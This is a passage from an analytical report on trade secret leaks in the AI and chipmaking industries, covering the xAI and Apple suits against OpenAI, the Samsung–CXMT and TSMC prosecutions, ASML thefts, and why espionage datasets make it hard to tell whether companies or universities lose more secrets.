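Lin dismissed the case on 15 June 2026, this time without permission to amend. She said that asking candidates about past projects is a routine part of hiring. A contrary ruling could make employers liable "any time they inquire about a candidate’s past work", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

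xAI gave notice on 13 July that it would appeal. The dismissal means that xAI did not allege enough against OpenAI, but it does not establish that Li took nothing or that OpenAI learned nothing from him.

### Taking documents and taking skill

California law helps explain why Lin would not infer use of trade secrets from the job moves alone. The state voids most non-compete agreements, which bar employees from joining a competitor. Since January 2024, it has also applied this rule to agreements signed in other states and allowed employees to sue over them.

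Some states let a company argue that a former employee will inevitably use its secrets in a similar new job. A California appeals court rejected this "inevitable disclosure" doctrine in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002) because the doctrine would have much the same effect as a non-compete agreement. In *Silvaco v. Intel* (2010), another California appeals court held that merely possessing a trade secret is not misappropriation.

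An engineer who leaves xAI for OpenAI can lawfully use the skill gained at xAI, but not xAI's files. Exact settings the engineer remembers might also be protected, but xAI would have to identify them and show that someone had disclosed or used them.

The restraining order against Li kept him out of OpenAI only until xAI confirmed that the files were gone, although he would still have remembered much of what he had learned.

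Neither lawsuits nor criminal cases measure the know-how that moves between AI companies legally in this way.

### How a court can infer use

A former employer rarely has direct proof that a competitor used its files, but courts accept indirect evidence. In *WeRide v. Huang* (2019), the self-driving company WeRide accused former senior staff of copying its source code for a new competitor, AllRide. WeRide's expert said AllRide could not have developed the driving abilities it demonstrated ten weeks after one of those staff left. AllRide also mounted its radar at the front centre of the roof, as WeRide did but most competitors did not. The expert said WeRide's code would be useful only with the radar in that position. The court found the evidence strong enough for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order made before trial.

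Similar mistakes can also suggest copying. A complaint by the software company Autodesk survived because a competitor's products allegedly had the same odd features and bugs as Autodesk's.

Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* argues that such evidence is harder to find in AI. Leading labs frequently release improved models, so a sudden advance may reflect their own research. The law firm also points out that developers do not fully understand how their models work, which would make it hard to trace a stolen file's effect on a finished model.

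The first point is stronger than the second. A court can decide whether a developer used a stolen training script without understanding why its model gives a particular answer. Code histories, internal messages and experiment records could show whether it did. But the developer holds these records, so the owner of the secret still has to reach discovery to get them.

### Apple's suit against OpenAI

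Apple sued OpenAI on 10 July 2026, less than a month after xAI lost its case. Apple also sued io Products, OpenAI's hardware subsidiary, and two former Apple employees: Tang Tan, who now runs OpenAI's hardware work, and Chang Liu, an electrical engineer. Apple's complaint contained much more about the new employer's own conduct than xAI's did. The comparison below draws on Mondaq's account of both complaints.

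| Issue | xAI's final complaint | Apple's complaint |
|---|---|---|
| How OpenAI got the information | Li presented it while OpenAI was recruiting him | Liu kept an Apple laptop and used a login flaw to download dozens of files while working for OpenAI; Tan told candidates to bring "actual parts" and prototypes to interviews |
| Whether OpenAI knew it was secret | Li used a slide marked "confidential" | Tan and colleagues gave recruits an internal Apple document about its security checks on departing staff |
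| What OpenAI did with it | Received the presentation | OpenAI or io had an Apple supplier use Apple's metal-finishing technique, misleading the supplier into thinking Apple had agreed |

Apple quoted a message in which Liu told a colleague still at Apple, "LOL, I found out I can access the [network storage], so funny". OpenAI denies wrongdoing and says Apple is treating ordinary job interviews as theft. OpenAI may also be able to use *Hooked Media v. Apple* (2020), a case Apple won as the defendant, in which a California appeals court said that employees' use of their own knowledge to benefit a new employer is not misappropriation.

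At a hearing on 14 October, Judge Edward Davila, who had sentenced Zhang, said he was "highly likely" to grant Apple an injunction. OpenAI then agreed not to use the disputed secrets while the case continued, and to make forensic copies of data on 14 employees' devices, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple*. The agreement is not a finding that OpenAI had used the secrets.

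Davila also ordered OpenAI to hand over some evidence early, partly because he saw a real risk that someone might destroy it. The order covered interview guides, technical presentations that mentioned Apple technology, and messages between Liu and another former Apple employee. He refused Apple early access to OpenAI's research documents on metal finishes, power management and batteries, according to the Italian report *Apple-OpenAI, il giudice ordina di consegnare chat e prove sui segreti commerciali* (2026). Those documents could be important evidence of whether OpenAI used Apple's trade secrets, but Apple will have to seek them in ordinary discovery.

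On 27 November OpenAI countersued. It alleged that an employee who returned to Apple after six months at OpenAI had sent more than 100 confidential files to personal accounts and described an unreleased product to senior Apple executives. Apple denies obtaining OpenAI's secrets this way. Neither company has yet proved theft. The trial is due to start on 19 July 2027, according to *Apple vs OpenAI* (2026).

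The dispute concerns consumer devices, although OpenAI is a leading AI developer. Even if Apple won on every claim, that would not show that OpenAI or anyone else had obtained the methods used to train a frontier model.

### Suing to keep staff

Companies may also sue to discourage their employees from leaving. OpenAI accused xAI of this when it asked the court to make xAI pay $1,041,859.90 of OpenAI's legal fees. OpenAI said it had written to xAI before the suit to ask what evidence xAI had, and that Musk had posted about the case before OpenAI's lawyers received a copy.

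To win the fees, OpenAI had to show that the claim had no reasonable basis and that xAI had acted in bad faith. xAI replied that it had evidence that former employees had taken confidential information. On 30 September 2026 the judge refused the request because xAI's allegations had fallen short but were not "objectively specious" (Konnath, 2026, *OpenAI Loses $1M Fee Award After Defeating SpaceXAI Suit*).

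A company that sues can have good reason to suspect a theft and also want to frighten other staff out of leaving. OpenAI says about 400 Apple employees have joined it, so Apple has an obvious interest in slowing the departures. OpenAI's counterclaims may also pressure Apple to settle. These motives are a reason not to count a complaint as a confirmed leak, though they do not make either side's allegations false.

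### What the number of suits measures

Plaintiffs filed 1,552 federal trade secret suits in 2025, according to the legal data company Lex Machina, as cited by Mondaq. This was about 20% more than in 2024. Mint reported that the 2025 total was the highest in at least a decade.

The count covers every industry, so it includes disputes over customer lists and chemical formulas as well as AI. It also counts suits rather than thefts. xAI's cases against Li and OpenAI count as two suits, although they concern some of the same files, and the dismissed case against OpenAI is still included. The count leaves out thefts that companies never notice, settle before suing or pursue only in state court. The 20% rise could reflect more theft, better detection or a greater willingness to sue.

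### What a domestic leak changes

If everything xAI alleged were true and OpenAI had learned how to train Grok 4, xAI would have lost an advantage over its competitor, but the know-how would still be in the United States. The country might even gain if OpenAI used the know-how to build better models.

Such a leak could still help another country indirectly. A foreign hacker may find it easier to reach a copy of the source code in a personal cloud account than the original on a company's network, and each additional company that holds a secret has its own insiders who could leak it. None of the evidence in the xAI case shows that another country benefited in this way.

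Some civil suits involve foreign recipients. Apple has accused a former engineer of taking Apple Watch secrets to a Chinese competitor, Mint reported. An engineer who had worked for Google in India posted internal material about its Pixel phone chips on social media, where people in any country could see it. A Texas judge ordered him to delete the posts and stop publishing Google's secrets, but the order could not undo the disclosure to people who had already read them.

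Extending research security rules to privately funded AI companies would do little about leaks like those xAI and Waymo alleged, because an engineer who copies files before moving from one California company to another may have no foreign post or outside funding to disclose.

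## Chip manufacturing secrets in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands

South Korean courts have convicted former Samsung employees of leaking or using Samsung's manufacturing secrets after moving to ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), a Chinese company founded in 2016 that is now the world's fourth-largest maker of computer memory. These convictions go further than the AI and self-driving cases, none of which produced proof that a foreign company had built anything with the stolen files. A Taiwanese court imposed a ten-year sentence in a case over secrets from TSMC's 2-nanometre process, but those secrets went to one of TSMC's own suppliers.

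### What a process recipe contains

A plant builds chips layer by layer on a disc of silicon called a wafer. The recipe for making a chip gives the type of machine and its settings for each step. CNews' *Дерзкий китайский новичок, покоривший мировой рынок DRAM, использовал украденные у Samsung технологии* (2026) mentions temperatures, pressures and the settings for cleaning, etching and implanting impurities in the silicon. The Samsung recipe in the Korean cases has about 600 steps and is for an 18-nanometre generation of DRAM, the working memory in computers and AI servers.

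Trial and error is so slow because making a chip takes so many steps. If each of 600 steps left 99% of the chips usable and faults occurred independently, only 0.24% of the chips would survive the whole process (0.99^600). At 99.9% per step, about 55% would survive, and at 99.99%, about 94%. Real faults are not independent, but engineers still have to get nearly every step almost perfect. A mistake early in the process may not show up until the finished chip fails.

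A wafer can take two months or more to complete the whole sequence. A team that waited for each result before making its next change would get about six attempts a year. Plants run experiments in parallel to speed this up. Even so, an experienced company typically needs three to five years to develop a new DRAM process, and a newcomer needs longer, according to *Кража века в мире чипов* (2026). A working recipe removes much of the search because it gives the order of steps and a set of conditions that have already succeeded.

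A stolen process recipe does not remove all the work of copying a chip. CNews notes that a copier must buy the same or compatible machines and tune them. The copier also needs the chip's layout, the dimensions of its parts and the masks used to print the circuit, which a process recipe usually leaves out. Engineers can recover some of this by taking apart finished chips, but that takes a skilled team.

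### TSMC and Tokyo Electron

Chen Li-ming worked on yield, the share of chips that are usable, at a TSMC plant. He then joined the marketing division of Tokyo Electron Taiwan, whose Japanese parent sells chipmaking machines to TSMC. Between the second half of 2023 and the first half of 2025, he repeatedly asked former colleagues for confidential information, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026). Some of it concerned the etching machines used in TSMC's 2-nanometre process. Prosecutors said he wanted Tokyo Electron to improve its equipment and win more orders from TSMC.

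Chen met his former colleagues in restaurants and private homes, where they logged in to TSMC's database remotely and the group photographed the screen with a phone. They obtained more than ten documents, according to 快科技's *台积电泄密案新进展* (2026). TSMC noticed irregularities in an internal investigation and went to the authorities in July 2025.

In April 2026 Taiwan's Intellectual Property and Commercial Court sentenced Chen to ten years in prison. Three other former TSMC employees received six, three and two years. Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* (2026) reported that the Supreme Court rejected the appeals of Chen and the engineer with the six-year term on 30 July, and that the other two did not appeal. A Tokyo Electron Taiwan employee, Lu Yi-yin, received a suspended ten-month sentence, and her appeal was still pending.

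The court also fined Tokyo Electron Taiwan NT$150 million (about US$5 million). It suspended the fine on condition that the company pay NT$100 million to TSMC and NT$50 million to the treasury. Prosecutors had argued that the company failed to supervise Chen properly. Investigators found TSMC secrets still in the company's cloud storage, according to Taipei Times' *Offenders sentenced up to 10 years for spying on TSMC* (2026).

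Tokyo Electron said after the first indictments that it had found no evidence of the 2-nanometre technology reaching anyone else. The company also sells machines to TSMC's competitors, so a better etching machine might in principle have helped them, but nobody has shown that it did. The case proves that secrets left the world's leading chipmaker, and the long sentence reflects how seriously Taiwan treats such leaks, but it is weak evidence that the leak changed what any rival could make.

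### How prosecutors link Samsung's recipe to CXMT's memory

The Korean prosecutors' account of CXMT runs from a written plan to a product on sale:

1. In August 2016, two months after CXMT's founding, its head of development drew up a plan called Project Hefei. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker CXMT allegedly used a written roadmap to steal Samsung DRAM* gives the alleged timetable: obtain Samsung's recipe by September, hire key engineers by October, finish development in July 2017 and make 10,000 wafers a month by August 2018.
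2. CXMT's Korean engineers first tried to reconstruct the process from memory, and the result was not good enough.
3. In September 2016 a Samsung engineer surnamed Park copied the recipe by hand onto 12 pages of notes and took them to CXMT. He thought that Samsung would easily detect copied files or photographs, according to VnExpress' *How a Samsung ex-employee smuggles $1B semiconductor technology to China*.
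4. CXMT's own recipe grew from 536 steps to 615, close to the 620 that prosecutors count in Samsung's. After that the order of the steps hardly changed.
5. In 2018 CXMT ordered about 1.5 trillion won (over $1 billion) of equipment in one go, instead of building up a production line in stages.
6. In 2023 CXMT began mass production of 18-nanometre DRAM. It was the first company in China to do so and the fourth in the world.

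Sources differ on step 4. According to *'CXMT 유출 혐의' 전직 삼성맨 2심 징역 5년 선고* (이, 2026), prosecutors told the appeal court that the recipe changed after CXMT hired a specialist in ion implantation, the step that adds impurities to silicon. *100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다* (채, 2026) attributes the change to Park. Both people could have contributed, but their roles matter because an experienced specialist can add missing steps without stealing anything. The similar totals are also weaker evidence than they seem, since two companies can divide the same work into steps differently.

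The physical evidence is stronger. In 2022 investigators in a separate case searched a server and found a presentation containing photographs of Samsung's 18-nanometre recipe. Prosecutors also say documents circulating at CXMT kept Samsung's internal labels and notes, according to *Подробный план по краже технологий Samsung появился через пару месяцев* (2026). Former Samsung engineers might use their old shorthand out of habit, but they are unlikely to have recreated photographs of the original recipe.

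Much of the insider account comes from a man surnamed Jeon, who spent 28 years at Samsung and then managed equipment investment at CXMT. He told the appeal court that no company would place such a large order at once without a recipe that was certain to work, and that he was "100%" sure the recipe was Samsung's. He inferred this from the spending, and said he had no experience of processes finer than 40 nanometres and did not know the 18-nanometre one. At his first trial he had argued that engineers could reproduce the recipe from memory, but on appeal he called this impossible. He was seeking a shorter sentence in the appeal, and the court gave him one partly because he had testified in another CXMT case.

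In a written statement quoted by Korea JoongAng Daily's *Ex-Samsung employee's chip leak sentence cut on appeal*, Jeon also accused CXMT's former chief executive, David Wang, of demanding Samsung's recipes from Korean staff in late 2016 and threatening to report them to the Korean government if they refused. Some Korean recruits joined through a fertiliser company that CXMT had set up. Their instructions were to send four heart symbols on WeChat if the authorities arrested them or stopped them from travelling.

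This secrecy suggests that people feared an investigation, but it does not show that every recruit knew about the recipe. Samsung's contracts barred staff from joining competitors for two years, so even an engineer who brought only experience had a reason to hide the move. Most of the other defendants say they did not know that anyone had stolen the recipe and thought the Korean engineers had built the process from their combined experience.

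The results so far, as of early December 2026, are below. They include one SK Hynix case that did not involve CXMT.

| Defendant | Role | Latest known result |
|---|---|---|
| Kim, formerly of Samsung | Headed CXMT's first development team | Six years and four months and a fine of 200 million won; final |
| Jeon, formerly of Samsung | Compiled equipment investment data at CXMT | Five years, cut from seven on 22 October 2026 |
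| Yang, formerly of Samsung, and several team leaders | Ran CXMT's second development team and key manufacturing processes | On trial |
| Park, formerly of Samsung | Allegedly copied the recipe by hand | In China, under an Interpol red notice |
| Kim, formerly of SK Hynix | Put confidential material in job applications to Chinese companies | 18 months, upheld in August 2026 |

The first Kim's conviction covers both the recipe and a conspiracy with staff at a Samsung supplier to take designs for machines that deposit thin films on wafers, according to 경향신문's *중국에 반도체 핵심 기술 유출한 삼성전자 전직 부장, 징역 6년4개월 확정*. The Supreme Court ruled early in 2026 that handing over a secret and using it are separate crimes, even among accomplices. The retrial court therefore added four months to his sentence, and the Supreme Court rejected his final appeal in November, according to 세계일보's *‘반도체 기술 중국 유출’ 전 삼성전자 부장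 재상고 기각*.

Prosecutors also allege that CXMT obtained SK Hynix's DRAM technology through a subcontractor in June 2020, according to Particle News, a news aggregator. The public account of this second route does not include how much of SK Hynix's process CXMT received or which products used it.

### How much damage?

Samsung spent 1.6 trillion won over five years developing its process. Prosecutors estimate that the theft cost it about 5 trillion won in sales in 2024 alone, and they put the national loss in the tens of trillions. Unlike the development spending, both loss estimates depend on what would have happened without the theft.

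CXMT's own sales provide a check on Samsung's alleged loss. Growth figures in *DRAM龙头过会 多元资本合力托举国产存储* (王, 2026) imply that CXMT's revenue was about 15.4 billion yuan, or roughly 3 trillion won, in the first half of 2025. Sales had been growing, so CXMT probably took in less than 6 trillion won in all of 2024. Samsung's alleged loss would therefore equal most of CXMT's total sales, even though SK Hynix and the American company Micron would surely have won some of those orders.

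The estimate could still be reasonable if it accounts for lower prices. A new supplier pushes down the price of every memory chip Samsung sells, including those sold to customers who never considered buying from CXMT. But the estimate also holds only if CXMT could have made little or nothing without the stolen recipe, which is disputed.

The boom in AI has since raised the value of any DRAM process. CXMT's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was more than eight times that of a year earlier, largely because AI demand drove up memory prices. AI processors also rely on high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers make by stacking DRAM chips. Reuters' *S. Korea Charges 10 with Leaking DRAM Technology to China's CXMT* (2025) reported the Korean authorities' view that the leak helped China progress towards making high-bandwidth memory. A company needs a good DRAM process first, but stacking the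 chips is a separate and difficult skill that it could not learn from the recipe for an 18-nanometre chip.

### Other explanations for CXMT's rise

CXMT did not respond to questions after Kim's retrial in April, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Samsung engineer handed 6-year jail sentence in South Korea over China leak*. But the prospectus for CXMT's share listing, *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书* (2025), says the company overcame the key technical problems of DRAM and developed and designed its products independently. This general claim does not explain the photographs of Samsung's recipe.

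Hiring explains part of CXMT's progress. The company offered Korean engineers at least twice their salaries after tax, and prosecutors say Yang and two colleagues each earned 1.5 billion to 3 billion won over four to six years. It also recruited in Taiwan and the United States. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, one executive, Ping Er-xuan, had worked at Micron, SanDisk and Applied Materials. Newmoney's *Μέσα στον πόλεμο για τα ταλέντα στον τομέα των μικροτσίπ* quotes Jeongku Choi, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, as saying that experienced engineers had helped Chinese chipmakers overcome significant technical difficulties.

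Hiring a whole team makes it harder to separate skill from trade secrets. A single engineer may know the settings for a few dozen steps, but a company that hires the people responsible for etching, film deposition, implantation and other steps may be able to reconstruct much of the recipe from what each of them knows. Some of that knowledge is ordinary expertise, and some could still be a trade secret. The failure of CXMT's first attempt suggests that memory alone was not enough, at least with the people it had in 2016.

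CXMT could also buy much of what it needed. It has said it built on technology from Qimonda, a German memory maker that went bankrupt in 2009. Its main equipment order came in 2018, before the broad US export controls of October 2022, so it could buy advanced machines from the same foreign suppliers as its rivals. These suppliers also send engineers to help install and adjust the machines.

CXMT also had public money. Its *关于长鑫科技集团股份有限公司首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市预先审阅申请文件的问询函的回复* (2025), a reply to questions from the Shanghai stock exchange, says that the city of Hefei controlled the company for a period ending in November 2020. A city-owned firm built CXMT's plant and gave the company loans or guarantees. Bodies belonging to the city, the province and a national chip fund still directly held about 30% of the shares when CXMT filed the reply. The company had accumulated losses of 40.9 billion yuan by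 June 2025, and a purely commercial business might well have given up before then. Stolen trade secrets could not have replaced this funding, though the factory would have made mostly scrap without a usable process.

These ties would also matter in an American court. A company that a city government controls could well count as a foreign instrumentality, which would make economic espionage easier to prove than it was against Linwei Ding. The timing of the copying would matter too, because private founders controlled CXMT at first and Park copied the recipe within months of the company's founding.

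The best evidence of CXMT's own research is its October 2026 announcement that it would release server memory with a design called 4F² by the end of the year. The design makes each memory cell about a third smaller. 조 (2026), in *송재혁 삼성전자 사장 "4F² D램 개발하고 있다"*, reports that Samsung and SK Hynix have worked on the same idea but have not put it into mass production. CXMT therefore had no rival's mass-production process to copy. However, the new chips' performance, yield and cost are still unproven, and success in 2026 would be weak evidence of how CXMT got started ten years earlier.

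It is unknown how many years the stolen recipe saved CXMT. 18-nanometre production began almost seven years after Park copied the recipe and five years after the date in the alleged plan, which is odd if the recipe was as decisive as prosecutors suggest. CXMT did start selling memory in 2019, using a 22-nanometre process, but the published evidence does not establish how much that process relied on Samsung's technology. A newcomer working alone might have needed ten years, or failed. The convictions make it hard to believe that the recipe was useless to CXMT, but it probably saved time only because CXMT also had the engineers, machines and money to use it.

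### The ASML cases

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on leading-edge chips. It has lost secrets at least three times, with much less visible effect on its competitors.

In 2018 a California jury found that XTAL, a start-up founded by former employees of an ASML subsidiary, had stolen software secrets. In 2019 a court ordered XTAL, by then bankrupt, to pay $845 million. ASML's chief executive at the time, Peter Wennink, denied that a national conspiracy was behind the theft. ASML later warned that Dongfang Jingyuan Electron, a Beijing firm associated with XTAL, was selling products that might infringe its rights.

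In early 2023 ASML disclosed that a former employee in China had taken data about its technology, but it did not consider the loss material to its business. In July 2025 a Rotterdam court sentenced a Russian former ASML engineer to three years in prison for passing chip technology to a contact in Russia, in breach of sanctions.

An ASML machine contains more than 100,000 parts, many of them from specialised suppliers that make nothing similar for anyone else. A thief with the drawings would still have to find someone able to make the mirrors and lasers. A DRAM maker that steals a process recipe can use it more easily, because most of the machines it needs are sold commercially.

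### Why a recipe can be worth more than a design document

The amount of material taken is a poor guide to its value. Ding copied about 14,000 pages at Google and built nothing with them, while Park allegedly took 12 pages.

A recipe for making memory chips has some advantages for a thief. It is written for machines that competitors can also buy, whereas much of the Google material described hardware that only Google had. Memory chips are standardised, so a customer can replace Samsung's with CXMT's without redesigning a computer. Recipes also go out of date slowly, while a document about running a cluster of AI chips may be obsolete once the next generation of chips arrives. Samsung finished its 18-nanometre process in 2016, and CXMT still chose to start mass-producing that generation of memory seven years later.

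Who receives a stolen secret may matter even more than the type of secret. CXMT had a plant, hundreds of specialists and the backing of a city government, while Ding had only a three-person start-up. Ding's files might have been much more valuable at a large Chinese cloud company, and Park's notes would probably have been worthless if he had used them to found a memory company that small.

### Laws that follow the technology

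While US research security rules are tied to federal funding, Taiwan and South Korea also have special criminal laws to protect technologies that their governments have listed as vital. These laws apply wherever the technologies are, including in private companies that paid for their own research.

Taiwan's list of "national core key technologies" includes chipmaking processes at 14 nanometres and below, and the related gases, chemicals and equipment. The National Security Act, as amended in 2022, makes it a crime to take or use trade secrets in these technologies for a foreign country, or to use them abroad without permission. Courts can also fine an offender's employer, unless it did what it could to prevent the crime. The Tokyo Electron case was the first against a company under these provisions. The risk of being fined for what is in its cloud storage gives an employer a reason to check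 what new staff bring with them. No US research security rule requires a private AI company to make such checks.

South Korea's Industrial Technology Protection Act also puts duties on the technology's owner. A company that holds a listed "national core technology" must take steps to protect it. If public money helped develop the technology, the company needs government approval to export it. If the company paid for the development itself, it must still report the export beforehand, and the government can stop it. Korean courts will also enforce some non-compete agreements. In 2023, according to newmoney, a Korean court blocked a former Samsung memory researcher from joining Micron. A California court would almost certainly have refused to do so.

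Laws that protect only technologies on a government list leave gaps. The SK Hynix employee in the table photographed 170 documents, about 5,900 pages, including image sensor technology, and copied parts of them into a résumé that he sent to Chinese companies, among them Huawei's chip unit. A court convicted him of disclosing trade secrets but acquitted him of violating the Industrial Technology Protection Act over the sensor technology, because the material did not meet the government's definition of advanced technology (여, 2026, *Ex-SK hynix employee gets prison term upheld*). This problem would be worse for a government that tried to list AI training methods, because the methods change faster than officials can revise a list.

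Such laws also do not stop a determined insider. South Korea's law had been in force for more than nine years when Park allegedly copied the recipe by hand, and investigators did not find the photographs until 2022.

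## Counting cases: thefts from companies and from universities

The prosecutions in the United States, Taiwan and South Korea show that companies lose valuable secrets, but universities might lose as many. Comparing the two requires a collection of cases sorted by victim. Of four well-known collections of US or Chinese espionage cases, only one gives the share of cases in which the victim was a university, and that share is at most 3%.

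That figure comes from *Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* (Kim, 2021), a study for the Committee of 100, an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans. The other three are a list by the Washington think tank CSIS, a collection by the former CIA analyst Nicholas Eftimiades, and a database by the magazine MIT Technology Review.

### What each dataset counts

Kim searched federal court records and found 190 cases under the Economic Espionage Act, against 276 defendants, between 1996 and 2020. In 3% of the cases, or about six, prosecutors alleged theft from "academic or governmental research institutions". Because this includes government laboratories, the share for universities alone may be lower. Kim sorted the victims by industry and did not give a total for companies, but most of the victims in the other 97% of cases must have been businesses.

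Kim attributes the low figure to academics building their careers on publishing, which leaves them few secrets to steal. This is probably right, but the 3% is a share of trade secret prosecutions only. A visitor who copies an unpublished idea from an open university laboratory may take something valuable without committing a crime under the Act, so the corresponding share of all lost know-how could be quite different.

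CSIS lists 224 reported instances of Chinese espionage against the United States from 2000 to early 2023. The list includes hacking, military spying and covert political influence, but leaves out most smuggling of controlled goods and more than 1,200 intellectual property lawsuits against Chinese entities. CSIS does not report how many incidents involved companies or universities. It reports that 54% sought commercial technology, but this is not the share that targeted companies, because universities can also own commercial technology and defence contractors are companies with military technology.

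The CSIS list is hard to use for working out the split between companies and universities. Some incidents appear twice, such as the hacking of 23 gas pipeline companies (June 2012 and February 2013) and the prosecution of a University of Arkansas professor (July 2020 and January 2022). Other entries cover many victims. One entry for March 2019 concerns the theft of maritime research from universities, and according to the appendix, hackers had targeted at least 27 of them. CSIS also treats some allegations as facts. It states that Jizhong Chen stole Apple's secrets to benefit a Chinese firm, although he had pleaded not guilty and no court had convicted him.

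Eftimiades's collection is larger and broader. He described 274 cases worldwide since 2000 in The Diplomat's *Uncovering Chinese Espionage in the US* (2018) and 595 in a 2020 article for Breaking Defense. By February 2025 he had 855, according to *Inside The Massive PRC Intelligence Machine Working On US Soil* (Cooper, 2025). He counts illegal exports, traditional spying and covert political influence as well as economic espionage, which made up only 23.5% of the US cases in 2018. His recent examples include an aide to two New York governors and two US Navy sailors, none of whom held AI or chip secrets.

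Eftimiades sorts his cases mainly by the Chinese organisation behind them. In his Diplomat article, he lists defence companies, drug makers, manufacturers and universities among the victims but doesn't give the share of cases involving each.

MIT Technology Review's database, published in December 2021, covers the China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign against trade secret theft, hacking and economic espionage that ran from November 2018 to February 2022. The department never defined what made a case part of the initiative, so the magazine combined the department's own list with other cases that officials had linked to it. It found 77 cases, of which 19 included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act and 23 concerned "research integrity", mainly researchers' failure to disclose ties to China. These categories are based on the allegation, so they do not show whether the victim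 was a company or a university.

A fifth dataset does divide cases by victim. *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (Nowrasteh, 2021), a study for the libertarian Cato Institute, identified 1,485 people who spied on US soil between 1990 and 2019. The government was the victim in 83.3% of cases, firms in 16.3%, universities in 0.3% and hospitals in 0.1%.

| Dataset | Period | Size | What it includes | Companies and universities |
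|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim | 1996–2020 | 190 cases, 276 defendants | Charges under the Economic Espionage Act | 3% academic or government research institutions; no company total |
| CSIS | 2000 to early 2023 | 224 incidents | Reported Chinese espionage against the US, including hacking | No split |
| Eftimiades | Since 2000 | 855 cases by February 2025 | Chinese spying, economic espionage, illegal exports and covert influence worldwide | No split |
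| MIT Technology Review | 2018–2021 | 77 cases | Cases linked to the China Initiative | No split by victim |
| Nowrasteh | 1990–2019 | 1,485 people | Identified spies on US soil; no remote hacking | 16.3% firms, 0.3% universities |

The government's share in Nowrasteh's data is high mostly because he counts the government as the victim of illegal arms exports. Many of the 172 Mexican-born "spies", for example, had sold weapons to drug cartels. Without the government cases, firms account for about 98% of the rest and universities about 2%.

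That is close to Kim's result but does not independently confirm it, because both studies count people whom the authorities identified, and many of the same thefts probably appear in each. Nowrasteh also excludes remote hacking, which CSIS found in 46% of its incidents and which lets a thief steal from a university without entering the country.

### Hidden jobs and stolen secrets

Most academics charged under the China Initiative were not accused of stealing secrets for China. Law360's *'Overheated'* reported that prosecutors indicted 23 academics but accused only two of them of economic espionage. Rowe (2023), a law review study of prosecuted professors, found none who faced that charge, although almost all were convicted of some offense. The two counts probably differ because they cover different groups.

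Prosecutors more often accused academics of hiding foreign jobs or funding from a US agency. According to Law360, they sometimes treated the omission as a multimillion-dollar fraud, on the theory that research is worthless to the agency if the grant application was incomplete. Many academics dispute that theory. Even if it is correct, the agency would have lost money without any secret necessarily leaking.

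Prosecutors accused Anming Hu, an engineering professor at the University of Tennessee, of concealing a post at a Chinese university while he received research money from NASA. They did not accuse him of taking trade secrets. Kim notes that Tennessee knew about the post. In September 2021 a federal judge acquitted him of all charges, finding that no reasonable jury could convict him. The Los Angeles Times' *Why Trump’s anti-spy ‘China Initiative’ is unraveling* (2021) included his case among seven failed prosecutions under the initiative.

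Counting cases like Hu's as leaks makes universities' share of the cases much larger. If all 23 research integrity cases were leaks from universities, universities would account for 30% of the initiative's 77 cases. The share would be less than 3% if only the two academics accused of economic espionage were counted, assuming each had a separate case.

Some of the hidden ties may still have involved a transfer of know-how. Carol Lam, a former chief federal prosecutor in San Diego, argued in a commentary published with Kim's study that collaboration with China was the real motive for such prosecutions, and that lying about it might be all the authorities could prove. But suspected transfers that prosecutors could not charge are a poor basis for a count of thefts.

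Disclosure cases also cluster in universities because the disclosure rules come with federal grants. Linwei Ding hid a foreign post from Google, but he had no funding agency to mislead, so prosecutors could charge him only once they had evidence that he had taken something. A dataset that mixes disclosure offences with thefts will therefore count academics, but not company engineers, for hiding foreign posts.

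### The Hao Zhang case

Even a proven theft can be hard to classify. Hao Zhang and Wei Pang met as doctoral students at the University of Southern California, where they worked on tiny filters that phones use to separate radio signals. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded the work. Zhang then joined Skyworks and Pang joined Avago, both US chip companies.

According to prosecutors, the two men took trade secrets about filters from both companies and used them in a venture with Tianjin University, a Chinese state university that made both men professors. FBI agents arrested Zhang in 2015 when he flew to Los Angeles. In June 2020 Judge Edward Davila convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The university's role gave prosecutors the link to the Chinese state that they failed to prove against Ding.

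A researcher could enter this case as a company case or a university case, depending on the question:

| Question | Answer | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Who owned the secrets? | Skyworks and Avago | Company |
| Who was meant to benefit? | A venture tied to Tianjin University | University |
| What was Zhang's job when agents arrested him? | Professor | University |
| Where did he learn the field? | A US university, on federal research money | University |

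A count of where secrets leave from should depend only on who owned them, so this is a company case. Other ways of classifying it are useful for different purposes, such as studying who seeks American technology. CSIS lists the case twice, once for the charges in 2015 and once for the conviction in 2020, so a careless count could record one company theft and one university theft.

Today's disclosure rules might have covered Zhang while he worked on the DARPA project, but the secrets in the criminal case belonged to companies he and Pang joined afterwards.

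### How detection changes the count

A theft enters these datasets only if someone notices it, reports it and persuades the authorities to act. Each step may work differently in companies and universities.

Large companies keep detailed records of what their employees open and copy. Google and Apple missed thefts as they happened but could reconstruct them later from their logs. A university laboratory where visitors use their own laptops may have no such records. Rowe points out that universities also lack the proprietary culture of a business, so their staff may not think of a loss as theft. Both differences would make thefts from companies more likely to appear in the data than thefts from universities.

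Companies also have reasons to keep quiet. A public case can alarm investors and customers, expose poor security and force the company to discuss the secret in court. A company that sells to China may not want to accuse a Chinese competitor. Companies can instead dismiss the employee or settle privately, and nobody outside will hear of the theft. Universities worry about their reputations too, so it is unclear whether companies or universities hide more thefts.

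Suppose, using invented numbers, that prosecutors bring 60 cases of theft from companies and 15 of theft from universities. If the authorities detect one in five thefts from companies and one in twenty from universities, there were 300 thefts from each (60 × 5 and 15 × 20). Companies would account for 80% of known cases but only half of all thefts.

The same arithmetic shows how large a difference in detection would overturn Kim's result. The table counts every victim outside his 3% as a company.

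| How many times likelier a company theft is to lead to a prosecution | Implied share of thefts from universities and government laboratories |
|---|---|
| 1 (no difference) | 3% |
| 4 (as in the illustration) | 11% |
| 10 | 24% |
| 32 | 50% |

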